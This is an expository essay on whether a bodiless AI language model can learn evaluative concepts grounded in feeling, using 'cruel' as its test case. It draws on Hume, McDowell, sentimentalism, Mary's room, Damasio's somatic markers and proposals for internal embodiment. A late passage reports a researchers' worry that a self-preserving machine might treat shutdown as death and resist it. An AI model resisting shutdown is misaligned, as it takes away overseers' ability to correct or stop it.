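# Can an AI without a body learn human evaluative concepts grounded in feeling?

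## Feeling, bodies and evaluative concepts

Words such as "cruel", "tragic", "disgusting" and "wrong" express evaluative concepts, which present something as good or bad in some way. People learn these concepts while feeling things, in bodies they have to feed, warm and keep out of danger. A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, learns the same words from writing, images and human ratings. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether this is enough for the model to grasp what the words refer to. The dispute matters in practice because some plans for safe AI rely on value learning, which means getting a system to infer what people value and act on it.

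"Cruel" is a convenient test case because it both evaluates and describes. *Thick Ethical Concepts* (Vayrynen, 2016), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts thin concepts such as "good" and "bad" with thick ones such as "cruel" and "courageous". Someone who calls an act bad condemns it and says almost nothing else about it, while someone who calls it cruel also says that somebody suffers and that the person responsible either wants the suffering or does not mind it. Bernard Williams, the philosopher who introduced the label "thick", held that the world guides the use of such concepts, since the facts have to fit, and that the concepts guide action, since the cruelty of an act is often a reason to stop it.

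### How a child and a language model come to the word

Children begin to develop a concept of cruelty long before they learn the word. *Moral Development* (Dahl and Srinivasan, 2026), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes the early stages. Within hours of birth, babies cry more when they hear another newborn cry. By their second birthday, most children sometimes try to comfort a person in distress. They also hit people, and their families show disapproval. By three, they judge that hitting is wrong and give the harm as their reason. Three- and four-year-olds typically maintain this judgment even when they imagine that an adult has given permission. Researchers still dispute whether this development depends more on feeling or reasoning.

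Conversation between children and their caretakers follows a similar course. Ramezani, Liu and colleagues (2024) sorted about a million utterances from such conversations in English by moral theme in *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development*. At age one, care and harm made up more than 95% of the children's moral talk. Two-year-olds said "help", "hug", "safe" and "hurt". Loyalty and betrayal still accounted for no more than 2% of moral talk at age six. So when children first hear "cruel", perhaps in a fairy tale or from a parent who catches them pulling the cat's tail, they can already connect the word to times they were hurt themselves.

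Feeling may even speed up the learning. According to *Acquiring religious words*, children learn abstract words with pleasant or unpleasant connotations earlier than neutral ones. In *Let's Talk About Emotions*, 123 children aged 4 to 11 and 27 adults supplied emotion words for short scenes, and the one clear division at every age was between positive and negative emotions.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how a language model learns from text. Software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The network uses the tokens so far to estimate a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure compares that estimate with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the network so that the right token would have been more probable.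 Over a very large body of text, tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The vectors for "cruel" and "heartless" are probably similar, because writers use the two words in similar sentences about similar acts. Many models also train on captioned images, which makes the vectors for a picture and the words that fit it more similar.

Human judgement enters training later. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, summarise the usual method: people compare a model's responses, developers use those preferences to train a second model to score responses, and they then train the language model to score well. Companies describe their training data only broadly. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Anthropic's *Training Data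 Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that users' chats may also go into training if they send feedback, for instance with a thumbs button, or otherwise agree. A photograph can show a man kicking a dog, and its caption may mention the pain, but neither contains the feeling itself.

Ramezani and colleagues ran a small test of how much moral understanding can be learned from text alone. They trained very simple classifiers on the moral talk of children and caretakers, in some versions using word vectors derived only from those conversations. They then tested the classifiers on tweets, Reddit comments and everyday rules of thumb that people had labelled by moral theme. The classifiers beat chance both at telling moral from non-moral remarks and at identifying the theme. So transcripts preserve part of what adults recognise as moral, even without faces, tone of voice or visible injuries. Scores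 were modest, but the same method did about as well when trained on adult moral language (0.65 and 0.61 on two of the moral-or-not tests, where guessing gives 0.5). This suggests that the crude method limited the scores at least as much as the use of children's and caretakers' talk did. However, sorting remarks by theme is a much simpler task than distinguishing cruelty from surgery.

### What a living body adds

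The transcript leaves out affect, which is how pleasant or unpleasant, stirred or calm, a state feels, whether or not the state has an emotion name. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on emotions and moods, watching a film that makes you cry counts as affective, while adding 2 and 2 generally does not. Psychologists often describe affect along two dimensions, valence (how pleasant a state is) and arousal (how activated it is). Excitement and relaxation are both pleasant but differ in arousal. Distress is as activated as excitement but feels bad. A person who watches a beating is likely to be high in arousal and low in valence.

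Emotions are more specific than that. On a common textbook account, an emotion such as fear of a tiger combines a bodily change, a tendency to act in some way, and a feeling. *Foundations of Emotion* (Tappolet, 2025) adds that emotions are caused by things that concern the person, such as dangers. Theorists disagree about whether fear and disgust are inherited bodily programs or categories that people learn and then use to interpret their bodies. *The role of language in emotion* (Lindquist, MacCormack and Shablack, 2015) takes the second view, and reports that people who temporarily lose access to the meanings of emotion words see scowls and wrinkled noses as merely unpleasant. If this view is right, words help to make the emotion, so what the child feels is less separate from what the child hears than it seems.

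Much of affect seems to involve the state of the body. Interoception is the sensing and interpretation of signals from inside the body, such as heartbeat, breath, hunger and pain. Tallon-Baudry (2025), in *Interoception* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, points out that most of it never reaches awareness, and that hunger depends only loosely on blood sugar and a good deal on usual mealtimes. Allostasis is the regulation of the body ahead of need, as when a runner's heart speeds up before a race. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett draws a sweeping conclusion from these processes, saying in a 2019 talk reported by the Association for Psychological Science that "there is a piece of your body in every concept that you make". Tallon-Baudry is more guarded, noting that bodily sensation is closely associated with disgust but less clearly with guilt, and that researchers still disagree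 about whether the bodily state causes the feeling or the reverse. The link between bodily sensation and horror at cruelty presumably falls somewhere in the range from disgust to guilt, but we can't simply assume where.

Kadambi and colleagues think a robot body would not supply what is missing, at least not by itself. They distinguish external embodiment, which is interaction with the surroundings, from internal embodiment, which is the monitoring and control of the system's own inner state. A robot with cameras and motors has external embodiment because it can see a cup, reach for it and register the angle of its own elbow. Internal embodiment in an animal involves keeping temperature, water and blood glucose within narrow ranges. The animal dies if they leave those ranges, and interoceptive signals matter because they bear on that. The angle of a robot's elbow has no comparable importance.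 A battery gauge is closer to an interoceptive signal, but recharging reverses anything a flat battery does to the language model that steers the arm. Engineers have built small artificial agents that must keep internal variables in balance, so some kinds of artificial needs are possible. As of 2025, however, Kadambi and colleagues found that nobody had given a large language model internal embodiment in the biological sense.

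Grounding is the connection between a word and what it is about by some route other than more words. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the problem in 1990 by imagining someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) explains why this fails. The learner looks up a word, then the words in its definition, then the words in those definitions, and eventually returns to words already looked up without having learned any meaning. For example, "cruel" leads to "suffering", "suffering" to "pain", "pain" to "hurt", and "hurt" back to "pain". It is natural to think that a person escapes this circle by feeling actual pain.

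In *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, Friedrich, Fischer and Raab (2025) argue that a language model's concept of "red" consists only in how the word occurs with others such as "apple", "sunrise" and "wine". That description fits a text-only model better than one trained on photographs of apples. They also report that people can ground abstract concepts in emotion and interoception. But they describe a hybrid view as the most widely accepted, in which people hold concepts partly in sensory form and partly in a format detached from the senses. So even in humans, experience may account for only part of a concept.

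Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that writers conflate five different things they call "grounding". The two that matter most for the concept "cruel" are referential grounding, which connects an inner state to the thing it is about, and sensorimotor grounding, which connects it to perception and action. Most people can refer to Neptune without ever having seen it, so referential grounding does not obviously require sensorimotor grounding.

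### Four things that learning "cruel" can mean

Part of the quarrel comes from the word "learn". To say that someone, or something, has learned the concept "cruel" might mean any of the following:

1. Applying it: sorting cases, including new ones, as competent human users would. Is it cruel to keep an octopus in a bare tank?
2. Explaining and predicting with it: saying why the prank was cruel when the teasing was not, or foreseeing that the victim will stop trusting the prankster.
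3. Knowing what the feeling behind it is like, in the way that comes from having suffered, or from having watched in horror while someone else did.
4. Caring: being moved to act by the judgement, as when a passer-by pulls the boys off the cat.

A person can have some of these abilities without the others. A skilled torturer can recognise cruelty, predict its effects in detail and know very well what pain is like, yet still carry on. A two-year-old who tries to comfort a crying sister knows something of hurt and seems to care, but cannot reliably tell which acts are cruel. A slightly older child may call a nurse cruel after an injection, misapplying the word because the pain is fresh in mind. The classifiers that Ramezani and colleagues trained had a slight ability to sort cases and none of the other abilities.

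In ordinary life, everyone who applies and explains "cruel" well has also felt something. Every historian who writes about Roman executions, for example, has been in pain at some time. People who lack one particular feeling come closer to the case of someone who can apply and explain the word without ever having felt anything. A language model may come closer still, so both matter to the argument.

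Whether a model feels anything is a separate question from whether it can apply the concept. Sorting cases well does not show that a model has feelings, and a system could in principle feel a great deal and still sort badly. Even in people, outward signs can occur without the feeling. The encyclopedia entry on emotions mentions disorders in which patients laugh or cry without feeling happy or sad. Researchers rely mostly on self-reports to study feelings in humans, but a model's self-reports are problematic evidence because it was trained on an enormous number of such reports by humans. Some philosophers think the two questions are linked because only a creature with feelings could sort well, but they have to argue for that link.

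### Three positions

One position is that an AI needs feeling to learn a concept like cruelty. On this view, cruel acts have in common the response they call for in creatures like us, so a system without that response will misapply the concept to new cases. A second position is that it needs a self-maintaining body, because things can matter only to a system that has to keep itself going. A third is that language is enough, because people have written so much about what is and isn't cruel that a system can learn the concept from their writing.

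The first camp can use an argument from the philosopher John McDowell. He held that an outsider to a community's moral outlook could not predict how insiders would extend one of their value concepts without understanding its evaluative point. But the camp needs the stronger claim that the outsider must share the insiders' feeling, and understanding a concept's point is not obviously the same as sharing a feeling. Kadambi and colleagues argue that the body matters. They say that present models "parse 'hunger' without ever knowing need", and they hope that artificial internal states would make AI systems more cooperative as well as better at understanding. Their case is therefore as much about whether AI systems care as about whether they can apply concepts.

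*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that if language models can refer to things at all, it is because people's practice of referring has left traces in how words relate to one another, and training can turn those traces into stable numerical relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière go further, arguing that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding, but they explicitly leave open whether the models understand anything.

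The three camps part on several points, most of which evidence can reach:

- Whether emotions are inherited bodily programs or learned categories. If people learn them largely through language, more of them should be there in text to find.
- How much human feeling depends on signals from the body. A weak dependence would hurt the bodily position most.
- Whether people who lack a feeling also lack the concept that goes with it, or manage with what others tell them.
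- How much of human feeling a model recovers from words, both in its ratings and in its internal workings.
- Whether a model's moral and aesthetic judgements hold up on cases unlike those in its training data. McDowell's outsider should fail there first.
- Whether judging correctly brings with it any tendency to act on the judgement. A model could satisfy everyone on the other points and still resemble the torturer on this one.

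## The philosophical case that evaluative concepts require feeling

Philosophers have long argued that some concepts depend on feeling, and four of their arguments bear on words like "cruel". David Hume published one in 1739 and John McDowell another in 1981. The third comes from the sentimentalists, who hold that moral judgements consist at least partly of feelings, and the fourth grew out of Frank Jackson's story about a scientist called Mary. All four can be summarised as "you have to feel it to understand it", but they imply different limits on what a language model could learn.

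### Hume, the pineapple and the mild man

In *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, which opens his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume divides everything in the mind into impressions and ideas. Impressions are sensations, passions and emotions as they first occur. Ideas are the fainter copies that people use when they think or remember. Both can be simple or complex. The taste of an apple is simple, while the whole apple, with its colour, taste and smell, is complex. People can form complex ideas of things they have never encountered. Hume could picture the New Jerusalem, with its golden pavement and ruby walls, by combining ideas he already had.

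Hume's copy principle covers only simple ideas. It holds that each one derives from a simple impression that it resembles. Hume observes that simple ideas and simple impressions come in matching pairs, and he challenges anyone who disagrees to name an exception. He argues that such a regular match can't be chance, so one member of each pair must cause the other. The impression must be the cause, because it always comes first. To give a child the idea of scarlet or bitterness, you show the child something scarlet or offer something bitter, since thinking about bitterness doesn't produce the taste. As further confirmation, Hume says that people born blind have no ideas of colour, and that nobody can form a proper idea of the taste of pineapple without having eaten one.

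Emotions fall under the same principle. In the second book of the *Treatise*, Hume says that pride and humility are simple impressions, so no "multitude of words" can define them. A writer can only list the circumstances in which people feel them, and readers understand the list because they have all felt proud. Hume applied the point to character in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), writing that "A man of mild manners can form no idea of inveterate revenge or cruelty" and that a selfish person has trouble conceiving the heights of friendship and generosity. A language model would seem to be much worse off than the mild man, since it has only words and some pictures to learn from.

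The remark about cruelty proves less than it appears to. The mild man has never wished to make someone suffer, but he has suffered himself and can be horrified by the sight of a beating, and those are the feelings most likely to help anybody recognise cruelty. Mild people use the word correctly. If Hume is right, the mild man cannot imagine from the inside why anyone would torment a cat, but he can still tell that tormenting it is cruel. Hume also thought the principle held "in a less degree" for the passions than for the senses, and noted that hardly anyone completely lacks a passion natural to the species.

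Hume also supplied a counterexample to his own claim. Suppose a man has seen every shade of blue except one. If the other shades are laid out in order from deepest to lightest, he will notice a gap where the missing one belongs, and Hume thinks most people will agree that he can fill it from his imagination. Hume dismissed the case as too odd to matter, but it suggests that a mind can sometimes construct a simple idea from its place among others. The mild man could presumably do the same, since he has felt irritation and resentment and might extend the line as far as revenge. The exception helps a language model less, because the man has seen all the neighbouring shades, while the model has at most the order of the feelings without the feelings themselves. It may represent revenge as further from irritation than resentment is and still, by Hume's standard, have no idea of any of the three.

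A better reply is to ask whether having a concept requires an idea in Hume's sense, something like a mental image. A woman blind from birth can know that ripe tomatoes are red, that orange lies between red and yellow, and that a red coat shows up well against grass. She can correct a sighted child who says that bananas are blue. She does lack something, but Hume's claim that a blind person can form no notion of colours describes it poorly.

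The principle also applies to all concepts, not just evaluative ones. Hume recommended testing a suspect philosophical term by asking which impression its idea came from, and taking failure to find one as a sign that the term was empty. A model trained only on text has no impressions of horses or staircases either, so by that test all its words are empty. Anyone who thinks that a model can learn "horse" but not "cruel" needs a different argument.

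### McDowell's outsider

In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following*, McDowell argues against non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes and do not state facts. Non-cognitivists usually treat a thick concept as a compound, so that "cruel" combines a neutral description with an expression of disapproval. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McDowell objects that if this were right, someone could learn the neutral description alone and, without understanding the disapproval, sort cases exactly as competent users do, including new ones, and notice mistakes. Nobody could do that, the objection goes, so the concept does not split into the two parts.

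According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, most of McDowell's opponents reject the first step and argue that a compound view need not let an outsider master the word. The claim that no outsider could master it matters more for a language model. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* collects the examples that philosophers use to support this claim. Margaret Little points out that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while the pain of a spinal tap is not. She sees no way to say what the cruel acts share without using the concept of cruelty. Simon Kirchin considers a child who badly wants some chocolate. Refusing to share it may be cruel, but it may be kind if the aim is to protect the child's teeth. Sharing may be kinder after all if someone has just hurt the child's feelings, and the list of other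 details that could matter has no obvious end.

McDowell accepts that two acts cannot differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some non-evaluative respect, but he denies that cruel acts must therefore share a non-evaluative pattern. Each act may be cruel because of its non-evaluative details, yet someone outside the evaluative outlook may be unable to pick out cruel acts as a group. Philosophers call this shapelessness. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* describes how McDowell supports this view with Wittgenstein's discussion of following a rule. A pupil who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 relies on inclinations acquired in training, and McDowell argues that nobody can grasp the rule independently of such inclinations. If arithmetic depends on them, it is unsurprising that the concept of cruelty does too.

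A good reply comes from Bernard Williams, who accepted McDowell's argument but allowed that an anthropologist could follow a community's use of "chaste" without sharing its sexual morality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he required only that she "grasp imaginatively" the word's evaluative point. Scanlon likewise reads Williams as asking for an understanding of the point. Those who think evaluative concepts require feeling can answer that the anthropologist imagines this point with her own feelings, by redirecting the shame or disgust she has felt about other things. People plausibly do it that way, but McDowell's argument gives no reason to think it is the only way.

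A language model also differs somewhat from McDowell's outsider, who starts from neutral descriptions of the cases. The model's training text includes novels, court judgments and family quarrels in which people call acts cruel, give reasons, make excuses and contradict one another. In these texts, insiders have already written down much of what the anthropologist has to work out.

Väyrynen objects that shapelessness is too common to reveal anything special about evaluation. Nobody has managed to define "horse" or "red" in independent terms either, and the same is probably true of "painful," which he does not count as evaluative. The same problem can arise in biology. Knocking out a gene may leave an animal's development unchanged because other genes do the same job, while removing a few cells may wreck it, so a biologist cannot easily replace descriptions of body structures with descriptions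 of genes and cells. Children and image classifiers both learn "horse" from examples without a definition, so the lack of a neutral definition of "cruel" is weak evidence that a system could not learn the word from examples. Väyrynen adds that the boldest claim he has seen anyone explicitly defend is that shapelessness may be true for all we know, and he replies that it may equally be false.

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that the cases a moral word applies to must share a descriptive pattern, one that a finite mind can pick up even if nobody can state it. They start from the fact that new descriptive information changes our moral verdicts. You learn that someone broke a promise and think the act wrong. You change your mind when you learn that breaking it saved a life, and change it back when you learn that many more people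 died as a result. They also point out that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples, then apply them to new cases with a fair amount of agreement. If the examples had no descriptive pattern in common, they could not have taught anyone how to apply the word to new cases, and the agreement would be a fluke.

Peter Tsu resists a related part of their case in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013). This part argues that because concepts apply to things in virtue of how those things are, which is a platitude, things that fall under the same concept must have something natural in common. A follower of McDowell can also reply to the point about learning by saying that the pattern is real but evaluative, and that children pick it up because their upbringing works on reactions they already have. A girl who has been teased until she cried can see at once what teasing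 has in common with pulling the cat's tail. A learner without such reactions would generalise differently from the same examples.

The two sides make different predictions about a system trained on examples. If McDowell's followers are right that seeing the pattern requires shared reactions, the system should handle cases close to its training but go wrong on unfamiliar ones, in ways that people find baffling and not merely debatable. More examples would do little to improve its judgment of new cases. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, its mistakes should become rarer with more examples, even on unfamiliar kinds of case.

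Neither result would settle the dispute about shapelessness. A model might fail because a real pattern was too complicated for it to learn. If it succeeded, it might have learned an evaluative pattern from human writing, which McDowell could accept. But success on unfamiliar moral and aesthetic cases would weaken the case that evaluative concepts require feeling, because a system without feelings would have learned the pattern, whether that pattern is neutral or evaluative.

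### Judging without sentiments

Hume also gave feeling a direct role in moral judgement. He thought reason establishes the facts about what a person did, but judgements of virtue and vice depend on an "internal sense or feeling", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* explains. Modern sentimentalists have developed this into theories of what it is to judge something wrong.

Jesse Prinz defends the stronger version in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007). He argues that to believe stealing is wrong is to have a lasting disposition to feel guilt if you steal and anger or contempt if someone else does. A juror who calmly condemns a theft can still have this disposition. But on Prinz's view, someone who would never feel anything about stealing does not yet believe it is wrong, even if they know all its consequences and know that everybody condemns it.

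Shaun Nichols gives feeling a smaller role in *Sentimental Rules* (2004). He argues that people learn rules from their culture and give special standing to those that forbid acts they would find upsetting even without the rule. In one of his experiments, participants considered a dinner guest who spits into a glass of water before drinking it. They tended to say that this was wrong even if the host allowed it, much as small children say that hitting is wrong even if an adult allows it. Participants were more willing to let the host waive table manners when breaking them disgusts nobody. Both philosophers also cite psychopaths as evidence, though psychologists disagree about how well psychopaths grasp moral concepts.

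On Prinz's account, a system with no feelings could use "wrong" only to mean something like "what people call wrong". The philosopher R. M. Hare described this in 1952 as the inverted-commas use of a value word. Nichols's account allows such a system more understanding, because it could learn the rules. It could even learn which rules people refuse to waive, since people constantly say so.

Borrowing a concept from other people, however, is a normal way to have it. Tyler Burge argued for this in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979) with the example of a patient who has had arthritis for years, knows a good deal about it, and comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge argues that the patient had a false belief about arthritis all along, rather than a true belief about an ailment he had defined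 for himself. He can think about arthritis despite his mistake because he belongs to a community that uses the word and defers to people who understand it better. By the same reasoning, someone who never feels moral anger but uses "wrong" as others do, and accepts correction, can have beliefs about what is wrong.

Burge's argument applies less clearly to a language model. His patient wants to use the word "arthritis" as doctors use it. Training repeatedly corrects a model, but whether a model wants to use words in any particular way is disputed. Some people must also understand a concept without deferring to others, because if everyone deferred about arthritis, no one could correct anyone. A sentimentalist can therefore accept Burge's point and say that the community's concept of wrongness depends on feeling, even though some members use the concept without having the feeling. A model could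 be one of those members, relying on humans who do have it.

It may also be easier to defer to others about what is "cruel" than about what is "wrong". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams thought an adviser can help someone discover that an action would be cowardly, but he doubted that many people would conclude that abortion is wrong just because a professor qualified in the subject said so. If he was right, a machine that learns thick concepts such as "cruel" by deference is doing something ordinary, but learning "wrong" that way is something people find odd in each other.

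Sentimentalism even suggests how a system without feelings could sort cases correctly. If an act is wrong because of how people are disposed to feel about it, an observer who knew those dispositions well enough could say which acts are wrong without sharing those feelings. Similarly, comedians can know which jokes will get a laugh long after they stop finding them funny.

### Mary and her first pain

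In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), Jackson imagined a woman named Mary who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision from books and a black-and-white television. When she leaves the room and sees something red, it seems obvious that she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical facts. He later rejected that conclusion, but philosophers still debate the thought experiment.

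Now suppose that Mary has never been in pain. She has read about nerve fibres, screams and flinching, and every memoir of illness ever published. Then she shuts her hand in a door. In *Feeling Pain for the Very First Time* (2010), Guy Kahane argues that such a person would learn not only what pain is like, but also that it is bad and that she has a reason to avoid it. She could have said "pain is bad" beforehand, but now she knows why people say it. If Kahane is right, a language model that calls it cruel to kick a dog is in the same position as Mary before the accident, because it gives the right verdict but lacks the most important reason for it.

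David Lewis gave the best-known reply in *What Experience Teaches* (1988). He agreed that lessons are no substitute for experience, using Vegemite as his example instead of pineapple. But he held that Mary gains abilities rather than a new fact: she can now remember the experience, imagine it and recognise it when it comes again. People usually acquire these abilities through experience, although Lewis thought that sufficiently advanced brain surgery could in principle produce them too. On this view, Mary had not been missing any fact about pain, so a missing fact could not have distorted her judgements about cruelty.

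Lewis's reply is more convincing about what pain is like than about why it is bad. After the accident Mary might well say "so that's why people make such a fuss", which sounds as if she has learned a reason. In *Phenomenal Knowledge* (1994), Earl Conee suggested instead that Mary gains acquaintance with the experience, which is neither a fact nor a skill and is closer to the way someone knows a city by having been there. This would explain why the accident feels like a discovery even if everything she believed about pain beforehand was true.

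Lacking an ability can still matter in practice. When people ask whether it is cruel to keep an octopus in a bare tank, they probably imagine being shut up somewhere with nothing to do. A learner who can't imagine this needs another way to answer the question. Mary has one because she knows all the physical facts in the story, but no real learner does. People born unable to feel pain rely on what others tell them, and a language model relies on a huge but patchy written record.

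### Which kinds of learning each argument would rule out

If the arguments were sound, they would limit a language model in different ways.

| Argument | Applying "cruel" | Explaining and predicting with it | Knowing what the feeling is like | Caring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hume's copy principle | Ruled out only if this takes an idea in Hume's sense | Ruled out only if this takes an idea in Hume's sense | Ruled out | Not affected |
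| McDowell's shapelessness | Ruled out for new cases, if only those who feel can see the pattern | Largely ruled out, on the same condition | Not affected | Not affected |
| Prinz's sentimentalism | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected | Ruled out |
| Mary's first pain | Not affected | Ruled out in part: the model could not explain why pain is bad | Ruled out | Not affected |

The condition in McDowell's row, which the feeling camp has to add to his argument, is also the easiest premise to test, because people can check a model's verdicts on new cases. Prinz's view is much harder to test this way. A sentimentalist could accept that a model classifies every case correctly and still deny that it believes anything is wrong, on the grounds that it feels nothing about those cases.

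## The case that values require a body that must keep itself alive

None of the arguments so far requires a body. As far as those arguments go, a creature that never needed to eat could have Hume's impressions and Prinz's disposition to feel guilt. People who think the body matters begin with the more basic question of why anything is good or bad for anyone.

A mouse stays alive only by constantly doing things that keep it from starving, freezing or bleeding to death. Grain is therefore good for the mouse and a cat is bad for it, even if nobody is around to judge. Cracking isn't bad for a stone in this way, because a stone doesn't have to keep itself alive. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio adds that creatures with minds can feel how well they are staying alive. A hungry mouse doesn't have to work out that it is short of energy, because being short of energy feels bad. According to Closer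 To Truth's *Damasio's Homeostatic Feelings and Emergence of Consciousness*, he thinks natural selection favoured feelings because they gave animals this knowledge when they had to decide what to do.

On this view, people build the rest of their values on a sense of good and bad that begins with an infant's need for milk and warmth. They draw on that sense when they call a soup delicious, a winter bleak or a prison guard cruel. A language model can use the same words, but the argument goes that it lacks this sense because nothing goes well or badly for the model itself.

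### Gut feelings and four decks of cards

Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis is the best-known account of how bodily states affect human decisions. He developed it to explain why some patients with frontal brain damage reason normally in tests but make ruinous choices about money and friends, and summarised it in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (1996). Suppose you lent money to a charming cousin, never got it back, and felt sick about it. Your brain links that kind of situation with that kind of bodily state. When another charming person asks for a loan, the link brings the state back while you are still imagining what might happen, and the unpleasantness marks the loan as a bad idea. You may notice this as a gut feeling, or it may influence you without your noticing. Either way, you can reject the worst options early and reason about the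 few that remain.

Damasio described two ways the bodily state can return. In the "body loop", the heart, gut and skin actually change and the brain senses the change. In the "as if" loop, the brain areas that normally represent the body take on the right pattern directly, without any change in the body. He thought the body loop came first, both in evolution and in each person's development, but that people might now use the "as if" loop more often. So even on his account, many decisions may involve only a representation of a bodily state. A system without a body might therefore be able to make such decisions if it acquired similar representations in some other way.

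Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues tested the hypothesis with a card game, the Iowa gambling task. Players pick 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks and try to win as much play money as they can. They are not told how the decks differ. Every card in decks A and B pays 100 dollars, and every card in C and D pays 50, but some cards also carry a loss. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists five losses totaling 1,250 dollars in every ten cards from deck A, and a single loss of 1,250 in every ten from deck B, so ten cards from either deck leave the player 250 dollars down. The losses in decks C and D are much smaller, and ten cards from either leave the player 250 dollars up.

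Healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while the patients kept preferring A and B. The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. Healthy players began to sweat slightly more just before they reached for a bad deck, seemingly before they could say which decks were bad. The patients reacted to wins and losses as they happened but, according to *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, never began to sweat more before choosing a bad deck. Damasio's group concluded that bodily signals had guided the healthy players before they knew which choices were good.

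Tiago Maia and James McClelland suspected that the players knew more than they had said. The original experimenters had asked only open questions, such as how players felt about the game. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (2004), Maia and McClelland had 20 students rate each deck and estimate its average result, the chance of a loss and the size of a typical loss. The students answered after the first 20 cards and then after every ten. Nearly all those who were choosing well could already give figures that justified their choices, and they could identify the best decks more reliably than they picked them. If players already know which decks are good, their choices can be explained without an unconscious bodily signal. Maia and McClelland also noted that the cards come in a fixed order and that decks A and B are ahead early on, so a player who starts with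 them isn't making a mistake.

In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied that the new study had neither included patients nor measured skin conductance. They welcomed the finding that players know more than they act on, because they took the hypothesis to be about what happens between knowing and doing. Another problem is that many healthy players like deck B, whose one terrible card rarely comes up. *Immediate gain is long-term loss* points out that even a study involving Bechara found this. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* collects other objections, including doubt that anyone has established whether the emotion comes before or after the choice.

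Even if the hypothesis is entirely right, the game tests whether people avoid losing money, not whether they understand what makes a deck bad. Some of Maia and McClelland's students could say which decks were bad and still chose from them. Damasio reported that his patients could still show their social knowledge in the laboratory. In their reply, Bechara's group also placed the bodily signal after the knowledge and before the action. This evidence supports a link between the body and caring much better than a link between the body and applying a concept.

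### Machines with something to lose

AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, ask whose goals these are. A chess program plays to win because somebody programmed it to, and nothing happens to it if it loses. Man and Damasio propose machines that would have self-preservation as a goal of their own and regulate their internal states to achieve it, as organisms do. They look to soft robotics, which uses flexible materials instead of rigid ones, and cite work on electronic skin that locates damage and materials that repair themselves. They think such machines might have equivalents of feelings, cope better with varied surroundings, and perhaps care about what they do.

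Kingson Man and Damasio later tried a small part of the idea in software with Hartmut Neven of Google. In *Need is All You Need* (2022), they trained a network to read handwritten digits and made the digits affect its learning rate, the setting that determines how much a network changes after each example. At regular intervals, the program tested a higher rate if the network read the current digit as 5 or more, and a lower rate otherwise. It compared the old and new rates on recent images and kept whichever worked better. They designed this so that a network that misread digits would risk harming its own ability to learn.

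The researchers then repeatedly swapped labels, so that every 0 might become a "nine" and every 9 a "zero". With no swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the vulnerable one. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, the ordinary network's performance fell almost to the level of guessing, while the vulnerable one kept improving.

The benefit may have little to do with vulnerability. A network in a changing world does better if something adjusts its learning rate well, and this one had a program that tested two rates and kept the better one. Man and colleagues compared it with a fixed rate and a randomly drifting rate, but not with the standard methods for adjusting rates automatically. They also did not try the same program on a network that the digits could not affect, which would have shown whether vulnerability made any difference.

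They also raise the worry that a robot built to preserve itself may treat shutdown as death and so have a reason to resist it. Their answer, which goes back to the 2019 proposal, is to give the machine more feelings so that it can understand other creatures' interests and have empathy. But a torturer also has a vulnerable body and understands the victim's interests, so these aren't enough to make a machine care about others.

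### Internal embodiment and safety

Kadambi and colleagues, including Damasio, apply this thinking to language models that also process images. Their paper appeared in the journal *Neuron* in 2026 (McNulty 2026, *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*). They argue that developers have concentrated on external embodiment, such as robot arms, and neglected internal embodiment. They think this matters for safety because human empathy and cooperation depend partly on bodily states that people share, and a system without such states might be indifferent to harm. Akila Kadambi, the first author, calls the human body "a kind of built-in safety system" in a statement quoted in Neuroscience News' *AI Body Gap*. People who are exhausted or unsure feel it and may slow down, and she says current AI has no equivalent.

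They propose giving models internal variables such as energy, heat stress and arousal, which would persist and change what the models find rewarding. In one test they suggest, a model would have to keep its energy or temperature stable while doing a job, and would sometimes have to rest instead of finishing. In another, several models would share an environment in which one model's state affected the others, and researchers would see whether they helped each other.

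The failures that Kadambi and colleagues demonstrate concern vision. A point-light display shows a human figure as about a dozen dots at the joints, and people recognise it at once. Gemini 2.0 mistook one for a constellation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better with an upright figure, but in October 2025 it and two other models still made errors when the researchers rotated the figure by 20 degrees. Those models are now well out of date. Gemini also improved from one version to the next without a body, and the researchers expect further training to help.

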